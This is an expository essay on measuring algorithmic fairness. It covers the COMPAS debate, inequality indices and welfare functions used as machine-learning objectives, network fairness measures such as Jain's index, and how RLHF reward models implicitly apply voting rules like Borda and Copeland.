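In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, while error rates bear on how it should treat people. She thinks fairness is mainly about treatment, but regards unequal error rates as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof. This seems the best use of ProPublica's figures, because Hedden's coin example shows that such gaps can have an innocent cause but doesn't show that the gaps in COMPAS do.

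### Different assumptions about the world

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian trace some disagreements about fairness to beliefs about the data. Their paper *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) separates the qualities that a decision should depend on from the measurements that the decision-maker sees. One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect those qualities with little distortion. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in those qualities, so differences in the data come from biased measurement.

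Under the first assumption, it is fair to give similar decisions to people with similar data. Under the second, doing so would pass on the bias, so the groups should receive similar decisions overall. A method designed for one assumption can be unfair if the other is true. Kleinberg and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no mechanism can be fair under both.

The assumptions matter for COMPAS because the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If half of each group reoffended, but police caught 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the recorded base rates would be 40 and 30 per cent. The false positive rates and predictive values would be wrong, so neither side could rely on its figures.

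This approach helps by turning part of the dispute into a factual question. Surveys in which people report their own offences could show whether arrest records exaggerate the difference between groups. However, the two assumptions are mainly relevant to the choice between equal treatment of similar people and demographic parity, which Chouldechova finds hard to justify for criminal risk. They don't directly settle the choice between predictive parity and error rate balance. Someone may also accept that the groups really differ, believe past injustice is the reason, and still object to decisions that make the disadvantage worse.

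### From a conception of fairness to a metric

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose starting with the purpose of fairness in a particular setting. The designer would then choose and defend a conception of fairness that serves this purpose before deriving a metric.

In one example, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp consider a bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan. They start from John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off members of society. In simulation studies, the error that harmed applicants most was a false positive, meaning a loan they couldn't repay. Equal selection rates would give more of these loans to disadvantaged groups, so they favour equal false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful error may be a missed disease, which would make false negative rates more important.

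Insurance leads to a different metric. If fairness means that people with similar risks should share the cost of bad luck, people who pay the same premium should have the same expected damages whatever their group. This is the insurance counterpart of calibration. If fairness instead means that everyone should share all risks, as in some health insurance schemes, everyone should pay the same premium. Joachim Baumann, who worked out the insurance case with Michele Loi, extends this kind of analysis in his dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), and identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

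The method resembles the derivation of the Atkinson index, which also starts with requirements and ends with a formula. But Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue only informally that a metric fits a conception, and they don't prove that other metrics fail to fit it. In the loan example the fit isn't exact, because Rawls's principle concerns how well off the disadvantaged are, and a bank could equalize false positive rates without helping them, by making more bad loans to everyone else. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest measuring the disadvantaged group's financial position directly if false positive rates turn out to be a poor guide to it.

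Applying the method to COMPAS would move the dispute from metrics to conceptions of fairness. Someone who thinks courts must not expose harmless people to unequal risks of detention would arrive at equal false positive rates, while someone who thinks courts must give the same evidence the same weight would arrive at calibration. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect the choice between conceptions to remain difficult in practice, and recommend that assessors state which one they use and why. Stating a reason is better than adopting a metric without one, because a defendant or a legislator can dispute the reason without using statistics.

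### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that all these approaches frame the problem too narrowly. The theorems assume that the groups have different base rates, that a program will sort people by risk, and that a high score will lead to harm. Under these assumptions, every choice of metric leaves some injustice. Green calls this formal fairness and contrasts it with a substantive approach, in which reformers ask why the groups differ and what the institution does to people with high scores. They can then try to reduce the inequalities behind the base rates, or change the decision so that a bad prediction does less damage. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also acknowledge that statistical metrics may not show whether an organisation uses its algorithms responsibly.

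Chouldechova's sentencing formula shows that the disparity depends partly on how courts use the score. Halving the range of sentences from 12 months to 6 would halve the disparity between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend, from 2.6 months to 1.3, without any change to COMPAS. If a high score led to an offer of drug treatment or help with housing instead of detention, a defendant wrongly labeled high-risk might benefit.

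Green's proposals take time, and judges have to decide now whom to release. Even a much gentler system would have to allocate limited places in treatment programmes, and unequal error rates would then determine who misses out. So designers still have to choose a metric, despite his objection. But a designer who considers only the scoring software may spend great effort on a few percentage points while the court keeps a penalty that matters far more.

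## Inequality indices and welfare functions as machine-learning objectives

When two programs both fail a fairness metric, the metric alone can't show which is fairer. Economists designed inequality indices for comparisons like this, and *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) applies one to algorithms. It treats each decision as a benefit to the person it concerns and measures how unequally a program distributes these benefits. Other researchers build a welfare function into training, so that training favors larger benefits as well as more equal ones.

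### Decisions as benefits

Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan. Here a positive decision is the favourable one, granting the loan, whereas in the COMPAS tables a positive was a high-risk rating. So a false positive is a loan to someone who won't repay it, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Speicher and colleagues score a false negative 0, a correct decision 1 and a false positive 2.

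They argue that a measure of unfairness should satisfy anonymity, the population principle, the transfer principle and subgroup decomposability, and should be zero when everyone has the same benefit. They choose the generalized entropy family, and in their experiments they set its parameter α to 2:

unfairness = (1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

where bᵢ is person i's benefit and μ is the mean benefit. (They describe the family as the only differentiable one with population and scale invariance. The theorem by Shorrocks that they cite also needs decomposability, since the Atkinson indices have those two properties as well.)

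Here are two programs that each judge two groups of four people.

| | Benefits in group 1 | Benefits in group 2 | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Program 2 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mean benefit is 1 under both programs. Under program 1, the squared benefits average 1.25, and half the excess over 1 is 0.125. If we replace each person's benefit with their group's mean (0.75 or 1.25), the same calculation gives the between-group part, 0.031.

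Program 2 has no gap between the groups, but its total is twice as high because it closes the gap by making two more mistakes. Whenever false positives and false negatives are equally common, the index is half the error rate. Two mistakes among eight people give 0.125 and four give 0.25, so in such cases counting mistakes ranks the programs the same way.

Speicher and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off is general. Among programs that meet the same accuracy requirement, they compare the one with the least between-group inequality to the one with the least total inequality. If the two differ in between-group inequality, the first must have more inequality within groups and a higher total.

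### Results for COMPAS and income data

Speicher and colleagues tested the index on two data sets. One was ProPublica's COMPAS data, covering 5,786 defendants. The other was the Adult data set, where the task is to predict which of 44,434 people earn more than $50,000 a year. On the COMPAS data, three standard kinds of classifier had accuracies of 65 to 67 per cent and total unfairness of 0.134 to 0.151.

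The between-group part was tiny. For one of the classifiers, it never exceeded about 0.01, while total inequality reached almost 0.6 at the worst cut-off. The between-group share grew when the researchers combined sex, race and age to form more and smaller groups. Some increase is unavoidable because dividing groups further can only move inequality from "within" to "between", until every person is a separate group.

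They also applied an existing method for equalizing false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, the between-group part of unfairness fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Over part of the range, total unfairness rose too.

A racial gap can be important even when it contributes little to the index. If we count a low-risk rating as the favourable decision, ProPublica's published figures give an average benefit of 0.93 for Black defendants and 1.05 for white ones. The index totals 0.184, of which inequality between the races makes up 0.0018, or 1 per cent. ProPublica found a large racial gap in wrongful high-risk ratings in the same figures. The between-race part is small because the group averages are close together compared with individual scores of 0, 1 and 2. Also, in a group's average, each reoffender rated low-risk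 cancels out a non-reoffender rated high-risk. An optimizer set to minimize the total would therefore reduce it very little by closing the racial gap. Speicher and colleagues accept that there may be legal reasons to concentrate on groups.

### What the benefit scores decide

The axioms apply only after somebody has decided what each outcome is worth. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. A strict program wrongly refuses 10 of them, a lenient program wrongly accepts 15, and neither makes any other mistakes. The table shows the index, again with α = 2, for four ways of scoring the outcomes.

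| Wrongful refusal | Correct decision | Wrongful acceptance | Strict program | Lenient program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The strict program is more unfair in the first two rows, and the lenient one is more unfair in the last two. The first row uses the scores from Speicher and colleagues, and the second uses those from *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), by some of the same researchers. The third row makes sense if a loan that someone can't repay does as much damage as a wrongful refusal. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would presumably say it does more, since they cite simulations in which such loans harmed applicants most.

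The last row only adds 1 to every score in the first. The ranking changes because the index is scale-invariant, so it depends on ratios between benefits, and ratios are meaningful only if the scale has a real zero. An income of zero means having no income, but giving a wrongful refusal a score of 0 is a convention. A translation-invariant measure such as the variance avoids this problem and rates the lenient program as more unequal in both rows (0.128 against 0.090). The variance would still depend on how much better or worse a wrongful acceptance is than a correct decision.

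The zero also restricts the choice of α. At α = 0 or below, a single wrongful refusal makes the index infinite, which rules out the mean log deviation. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2, which fails transfer sensitivity, so the index gives no extra weight to gaps near the bottom.

A score of 2 for wrongful acceptance also encourages leniency. Suppose 10 applicants in 100 will repay, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the others. Refusing everyone is correct 90 per cent of the time and gives an index of 0.056, while lending to everyone is correct 10 per cent of the time and gives 0.012. Speicher and colleagues prove that, with α = 2, accepting everyone minimizes the index whenever fewer than half of such a group deserve acceptance. In their experiments, unfairness also rose steadily as the classifiers rejected more people.

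They acknowledge that the benefit values could differ and should depend on the context. They present this flexibility as an advantage, because suitable values reproduce the usual group metrics. Giving 1 to everyone the program accepts and 0 to everyone else leads to demographic parity. Giving 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake leads to equal accuracy, and restricting this to people who deserve a particular decision leads to equal error rates. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe therefore becomes a dispute about which benefits to count and for whom.

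Even the choice between counting successes and counting failures can change which program an index rates as more unfair. In one of Speicher and colleagues' examples, everyone should get a negative decision, and 70 per cent of the people belong to group A and 30 per cent to group B. The first program makes mistakes about 80 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B, and the second makes mistakes about 60 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B. Scored on correct decisions, the between-group part of the index is 0.06 for the first program and 0.04 for the second, so the first is more unfair. Speicher and colleagues see this as an improvement on comparing the gap between the groups' error rates, which is the same for both programs, because the index takes group size into account. But scored on mistakes, the same index gives 0.008 for the first program and 0.010 for the second, so the second is more unfair.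 The Gini index behaves similarly when researchers switch from survival to mortality.

### Equality at a lower level

An inequality index is zero whenever everyone has the same benefit, however small that benefit is. Heidari and colleagues compare a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The equal distribution is better by any inequality index, although the other gives four people more and the fifth only 0.02 less.

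Tighter fairness constraints can have a similar effect on groups. Suppose a bank approves 40 per cent of the applications from one group and 30 per cent from another, and a new rule limits the gap to 8 percentage points. The bank can comply by approving 35 and 28 per cent. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) proves that a similar result is possible with support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, when designers limit the gap between two groups. The paper measures a group's welfare by how many of its members get a favourable decision. Whenever the limit affects the trained classifier, some tightening of it makes neither group better off, and in some cases a tightening makes both worse off. A designer who always prefers the "more fair" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle.

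This result also depends on what counts as a benefit. If some of the lost approvals were loans that people couldn't repay, those people may be better off without them. But Hu and Chen are right that a smaller gap is not in itself evidence that anyone has gained.

Heidari and colleagues respond by requiring a minimum level of welfare. They train a model to minimize prediction error while keeping the average of bᵖ at or above a threshold τ, where b is a person's benefit and p lies between 0 and 1. Raising b to the power p gives extra weight to people with small benefits. This measure ranks distributions with the same mean in the same order as the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − p, so at a given mean, setting a minimum for welfare also sets a maximum for inequality. If the means differ, the measure can rank a less equal distribution higher, as it does in the example with five people. The constraint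 is also convex, so it adds no misleading local optima, and ordinary methods can find the exact solution to standard convex training problems.

In experiments on the COMPAS data, raising the floor reduced inequality and narrowed the racial gaps in error rates, with some loss of accuracy. But the model achieved this largely by raising the constant that it adds to everybody's prediction. If that constant is raised far enough, every defendant gets a favourable prediction and the gaps disappear. Maximizing welfare alone would always lead to that outcome, because the measure counts only the defendants and leaves out anyone harmed by a later crime. Only the accuracy requirement counteracts this, so τ determines how much accuracy to give up for the defendants' benefit, and no axiom sets its value.

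Hu and Chen suggest a way to expose such judgements. They show that one can interpret a trained classifier as if it maximized a weighted sum of people's utilities, and work out the weights. At the maximum, giving a little more of the good to anyone must add the same amount to the weighted sum, so someone who would gain twice as much from it must have half the weight. Such weights exist for any classifier, and many sets of them fit when the decisions are yes-or-no, so finding them doesn't justify the classifier. But a bank that learned that its classifier implicitly gives some applicants half the weight of others would have to explain why.

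### Cousins's axioms

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, asks which welfare functions a designer may use and states nine axioms for them. These functions combine one number per group, such as the average utility or loss of its members, into one number for the whole population.

| Axiom | In words | What it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one group's value rises and no other falls, the result rises | |
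| Symmetry | Relabelling the groups makes no difference | |
| Continuity | Small changes never make the ranking jump | |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | Groups with the same value under both options don't affect the comparison | With the three axioms above, the result is F(Σ wᵢ f(Sᵢ)) for some increasing F and f |
| Independence of common scale | Multiplying all values by the same number keeps the ranking | f is a logarithm or a power |
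| Multiplicative linearity | Doubling every value doubles the result | |
| Unit scale | If every group has 1, the result is 1 | With multiplicative linearity, F undoes f |
| Transfer principle | More equal utilities with the same mean don't lower welfare | p ≤ 1 for utilities |
| Reversed transfer principle | More equal losses with the same mean don't raise total harm | p ≥ 1 for losses |

In the table, Sᵢ is the value for group i and wᵢ is its weight, normally its share of the population. The first seven axioms leave only the power means:

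M_p = (Σ wᵢ Sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The power mean is the ordinary mean when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. It approaches the lowest value as p goes to negative infinity and the highest as p goes to infinity.

For utilities, M_p is the equally-distributed equivalent used in the Atkinson index, with ε = 1 − p. Cousins writes it as the mean multiplied by (1 − Atkinson). An exponent of 0 corresponds to ε = 1, and an exponent of −1 to ε = 2. Kraay and colleagues' welfare gap, which the World Bank calls the Prosperity Gap, implies ε = 2.

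Cousins's theorem derives the sum from the first three axioms, but the derivation also needs independence, because the Gini's welfare function satisfies the first three and isn't a sum of this kind. His transfer principle also needs correcting, because it applies whenever nobody ends up further from the mean. Taken literally, it would require (1, 4, 4) and (5, 2, 2) to have the same welfare, since each person is equally far from the mean of 3 in both. But their geometric means differ, at 2.52 and 2.71. The ordinary transfer principle avoids this problem and still gives p ≤ 1.

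Cousins calls the power means "effectively the only reasonable family", but this depends heavily on the independence axiom, which says that groups unaffected by a change can't alter whether it counts as an improvement. Suppose a change moves two groups from (20, 20) to (10, 40) and leaves a third group's value the same. The Gini's welfare function gives three groups weights of 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. If the third group has 0, the change lowers the weighted sum from 80 to 70. If the third group has 100, the change raises it from 260 to 270. Independence forbids this reversal. Yet rank-weighted functions fitted better than sums for most of the French respondents who passed Aymeric and Magdalou's checks. Cousins acknowledges that rank-weighted functions violate at least one of his axioms.

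### Losses and the missing zero

Machine-learning systems usually minimize a loss, such as an error rate, and Cousins's main proposal is to apply the axioms directly to losses. He calls the resulting measure of total harm "malfare". When p = 1, malfare is the average loss, and as p grows, it puts more weight on the group with the highest loss.

Subtracting a loss from a constant to get a utility can make the ranking of programs depend on the constant, though the method seems simpler. Suppose an uneven program has error rates of 10 and 40 per cent in two groups of equal size, and an even program has a rate of 27 per cent in both.

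| Measure | Uneven program | Even program | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfare with p = 2 | 29.2 | 27 | Even |
| Geometric mean of 100 − error rate | 73.5 | 73 | Uneven |
| Geometric mean of 50 − error rate | 20 | 23 | Even |

Subtracting the error rate from 100 at least gives a natural quantity, accuracy. But many losses have no maximum, so any constant to subtract them from would be arbitrary. Cousins shows that as the constant grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain average, and the extra weight on the worse-off group disappears. He concludes that no such simple conversion makes a welfare function equivalent to a malfare function, except for the plain average and functions that depend only on the worst-off group.

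Working with losses avoids the arbitrary zero in Speicher and colleagues' benefits, because a loss of zero means a perfect prediction. We still have to choose what to count. In the earlier example, program 1 has an error rate of 25 per cent in both groups and program 2 has 50 per cent in both. Program 1 therefore has lower malfare under every malfare function, which seems right. But its two groups also count as equally well off, although the only mistake in group 1 is a wrongful refusal and the only one in group 2 is a wrongful acceptance. Differences within a group don't count either, unless they affect the group's average.

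Losses also have a statistical advantage. Designers estimate each group's loss from a sample, and with p of 1 or more, the error in malfare is never larger than the largest error for any group. With 400 people from each of five groups and losses between 0 and 1, the estimate for a given model is within 0.08 of the true value with 95 per cent probability, by Cousins's bound. Welfare functions can be much less stable. If everyone in one group has a utility of 1, and each person in another has a 1 per cent chance of a utility of 1 and otherwise has 0, the geometric mean of the groups' average utilities is 0.1. But a sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37 per cent chance of containing only zeros, which would make the estimate 0. For the generalized entropy measure, *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) proves that the value in a sample is probably close to the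 true one.

Cousins tested malfare on the Adult data with five racial groups and values of p from 1 to 32. With p = 1, the classifier did badly for small groups, as one might expect when 85 per cent of the people are white. As p rose, loss first fell mainly for Black people, who make up nearly 10 per cent of the data and had a high loss. At larger values of p, loss fell sharply for Native Americans, who make up 1 per cent and had an even higher loss. Losses for white and Asian people generally increased.

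Part of the improvement for small groups came from overfitting. The classifier fitted the roughly 400 people in the smallest groups much better in training than on new data, and this gap grew with p. So a designer who cares most about the worst-off group has a practical reason not to set p too high. Cousins also divided each group's loss by its share of high earners, to allow for differences between the groups. The axioms neither require nor forbid this adjustment, but it can change which group counts as worst off.

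As with the inequality-aversion parameter, the axioms leave p open, although a portfolio of models can cover the whole range.

### The same family in computer networks

Engineers who divide capacity among the users of a computer network had already derived a closely related family. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, constructed it from five axioms, and Lan and Chiang (2011), in *Measuring fairness*, proved that exactly one family satisfies a set of five. Lan (2019), in the encyclopedia article *Fairness*, lists them:

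- **Continuity:** small changes in the allocation have small effects.
- **Homogeneity:** multiplying every user's capacity by the same number multiplies the fairness score by a fixed power of that number.
- **Saturation:** when all users have equal shares, adding one more makes less and less difference to the score as their number grows.
- **Partition:** one can calculate the fairness of the whole system from the fairness of its parts, however one divides it.
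- **Starvation:** giving everything to one of two users is no fairer than giving each of them half.

The starvation axiom is far weaker than the transfer principle, and the transfer principle would be controversial if many engineers shared the views of Amiel and Cowell's students. But Lan and colleagues prove that any measure satisfying their axioms also respects transfers. Their result evidently depends largely on the partition axiom, as Cousins's does on independence. Someone who rejects the transfer principle must therefore also reject at least one of these innocent-looking axioms.

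With equally important users, Lan's formula has a simple form. Let T be the total capacity and sᵢ user i's share of it. Written with Cousins's exponent p, fairness is

± Tʳ / M_p(s₁, …, sₙ)

with a minus sign if p is below 1 and a plus sign if it is above 1. The number r sets how much the total matters. When r = 0, only the shares count, and for p below 1 the measure ranks allocations exactly as the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − p does. When r = −1, the totals cancel out and, again for p below 1, it ranks them by the power mean of the capacities themselves, as Cousins's welfare functions do. The network family therefore contains both inequality indices and welfare functions, and a user has to choose r as well as p.

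Engineers often use this approach under the name α-fairness. They choose the allocation that maximizes the sum over users of x^(1−α)/(1−α), where x is a user's capacity and α is the same parameter as Atkinson's ε. When α = 1, the result is "proportional fairness", and as α grows without limit, the worst-off user gets absolute priority.

Another member of the family is Jain's index, which Raj Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe proposed in 1984:

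J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²)

Jain's index, J, runs from 1/n, when one user has everything, to 1, when all users have the same amount. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* proves that a small transfer from a user with more to a user with less raises the index, and suggests that the index also suits income distributions. Economists already had an equivalent measure in the coefficient of variation (CV), since J = 1/(1 + CV²). J also equals 1/(1 + 2·GE(2)), so it ranks distributions in the same order as Speicher and colleagues' measure with α = 2.

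*How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out that an allocation that maximizes Jain's index need not be Pareto-optimal. For example, the index is 1 when two users have 1 unit each and 0.96 when they have 2 and 3, although both users prefer the second allocation. All pure inequality indices have this weakness when used as objectives.

### Several indices side by side

Some recent papers that use these indices present them as a list of options to choose from. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a framework for expressing fairness measures in a common form, defines Jain's index, the Gini and the Theil index one after another, reversing the Theil index so that higher values mean more fairness. It describes the Gini as closer to social applications and Jain's index as widely used in computer networks. These descriptions are a reasonable guide to which index is customary in each field, but the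 field an index comes from doesn't determine how much weight the worst-off should get.

*The Optimization Trilemma* (2026), which is about coordinating many independent agents, includes Jain's index in an appendix on other fairness measures. It proves that, under its assumptions, the index converges to a fixed value as the number of agents grows. This statistical property is useful for predicting how a large system will behave, but it gives no reason to prefer Jain's index to the Gini.

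*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) includes the generalized entropy measure in a table with other metrics. It gives a reason related to an axiom, calling the split into within-group and between-group parts the measure's most interesting property. But the printed formula has α(1 − α) in the denominator instead of α(α − 1), so for α = 2 every unequal distribution gets a negative score. A program that minimized this version would make benefits as unequal as it could. Testing the formula on a single transfer from a richer to a poorer person would reveal the mistake.

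Reporting several indices helps only if they can give different rankings. Jain's index, the coefficient of variation and generalized entropy with α = 2 always give the same ranking, so agreement among them is no more convincing than any one of them alone. Jain's index, the Gini and the Theil index can give different rankings. For example, Jain's index is 0.780 for society A (10, 55, 55) and 0.774 for society B (20, 30, 70), so A is fairer by that index. A is also fairer by the Gini, but B is fairer by the Theil index. Choosing A because it is fairer by two of the three indices would be arbitrary, because replacing the Gini with the mean log deviation would reverse the majority.

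Two indices can rank allocations in the same order and still differ greatly on how much fairer one is than another. Lan compares capacities of (1, 2, 3) with (1, 10, 100). The ratio of the smallest capacity to the largest is 0.33 for the first allocation and 0.01 for the second, which makes the first 33 times as fair. Jain's index is 0.86 for the first and 0.41 for the second, which makes the first only about twice as fair. This difference can change which allocation a program picks if it maximizes total capacity plus some multiple of fairness. The first allocation has 6 units of capacity in total and the second has 111. With a multiplier of 300, the program picks the second allocation if it uses the ratio (114 against 106) and the first if it uses Jain's index (263 against 233).

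## Human feedback: choosing how a reward model settles disagreement

A designer who trains a classifier with one of Cousins's power means has chosen a formula for combining groups. Chatbot developers also combine the judgements of people who disagree, but they rarely choose a formula for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people are shown two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

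### From comparisons to rewards

Most developers use a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y has a reward r(y), and the probability that somebody prefers y to z depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training looks for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, a sum over all comparisons:

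Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds little to the loss if the preferred response is far ahead, and a lot if it is far behind.

The method makes sense if there is one correct ranking and people sometimes misjudge it, because the errors then average out. But people may also disagree because they have different values. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one reward then becomes a way of aggregating preferences, not just statistical estimation.

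### A voting rule that nobody chose

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two. Ranking options by their total wins is called the Borda count.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Red gets the highest reward even though most people rank blue first. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 per cent do.

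The two methods agree because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Otherwise, a small change in that response's reward would lower the loss. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the rewards must follow the order of actual wins. The argument assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that each response can have any reward. Halpern and colleagues trace parts of the argument back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

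One argument for Borda's rule is that it favours broadly acceptable options. Everybody ranks red first or second, while two people put blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference may be one reason why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". But developers who use the Bradley–Terry loss have mostly adopted Borda's rule without justifying it, and a small technical decision can replace it with another rule. Many developers first replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority. Blue beats two colours and red beats one, so blue now comes first.

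Later training can magnify the difference. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the chatbot's probability of giving a response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the chatbot initially gave red and blue equally often, red becomes 1.4 times as likely as blue with β = 1 and 21 times as likely with β = 10.

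### Arrow's theorem

Without green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Green comes directly after red in all five rankings, so its position gives no evidence about whether people prefer red or blue. If the colours were responses to a prompt, green could be a clumsier paraphrase of red. Adding that paraphrase to the data can change which of the other two responses gets the higher reward.

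The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some flaw of this general kind is hard to avoid. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It lists three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Unanimity:** if everybody prefers y to z, the collective ranking puts y above z.
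- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of y and z depends only on how people rank y against z.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all three conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this result to human feedback. It also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule satisfying universal domain and unanimity can respect the individual rights of more than one person.

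Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, don't conclude that aggregation is hopeless. The lesson they draw is to weaken the independence condition, which leaves many methods to choose from. They illustrate the choice with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
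| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count ranks these options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs gives B, C, A. The majority preferences form a cycle, since 12 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a single score per response can't capture cyclic preferences. Any reward model that ranks the three must therefore contradict at least one majority. Ranked pairs contradicts the narrowest one, which prefers A to B.

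Another option is a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability instead of ranking them. The probabilities are chosen so that no other option or mixture of options beats the lottery on average. For these voters, it picks A with a probability of 27 per cent, B with 64 per cent and C with 9 per cent. For the five people and their colours, it always picks blue. Halpern and colleagues describe a training method, Nash learning from human feedback, that aims for such a lottery directly, without a reward model.

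### Linear social choice

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that elections differ from human feedback in ways that affect how we should read theorems about voting. For example, voters in an election can rank all the candidates, but a reward model has to score texts that nobody has compared. It scores them by using features they share with texts that people have compared.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, built this into a model that they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of numerical features x, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, with the same weights for all responses. Each person's own ranking also comes from some set of weights. The problem is to find one set of weights for everybody. Ge and colleagues state two axioms:

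- **Pareto optimality:** if everybody prefers y to z, y gets the higher reward. (This is Arrow's unanimity condition.)
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, and some set of weights produces that ranking, the rewards must follow it.

The standard method violates both. The following example has four responses with two features, length and evidence. Ann and Bob like length but care twice as much about evidence. Cat only wants responses to be short.

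| Response | Length | Evidence | Ann and Bob (length + 2 × evidence) | Cat (−length) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 21 | 40 | 101 | −21 | 0.83 |
| X | 11 | 40 | 91 | −11 | 0.62 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |

All three people prefer Z to Y. But minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over all their comparisons gives weights of about 0.02 for length and 0.01 for evidence, so Y gets the higher reward.

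This happens because the same two weights have to fit all six pairs. W and X score about 40 points higher on evidence than Y and Z. With a large weight on evidence, the model would predict that almost everyone prefers W to Y, when a third of people don't, so the fitted weight stays low. Y and Z differ by only one point on each feature, so putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

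The mistake matters even though Y and Z are nearly identical, because the reward model uses the same weights for every new response. If one response is 40 points shorter than another and has 40 points more evidence, Ann, Bob and Cat will all prefer it, but its reward will be 0.4 lower. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to write longer responses with less evidence.

Ge and colleagues prove that every convex loss that never decreases as a disagreement with a voter grows leads to violations of both axioms in some cases, so switching to another such loss doesn't help. Their example has six responses. The printed proof gives one group of voters weights that don't produce the group's ranking, but a larger weight on the second feature fixes this. The violation of Pareto optimality comes from the limited reward model, because Borda's rule always respects unanimous preferences.

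A suitable loss that uses only the majority's choice on each pair satisfies majority consistency. But with linear rewards, no rule that uses only these choices can guarantee Pareto optimality. In ordinary elections, by contrast, the Copeland rule satisfies both axioms.

Ge and colleagues therefore adapt the Copeland rule in three steps:

1. Discard every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference or that no set of weights can produce.
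2. Among the remaining rankings, find the responses that can come first, and put the one with the highest Copeland score there.
3. Fill the second place in the same way, then the third, and so on.

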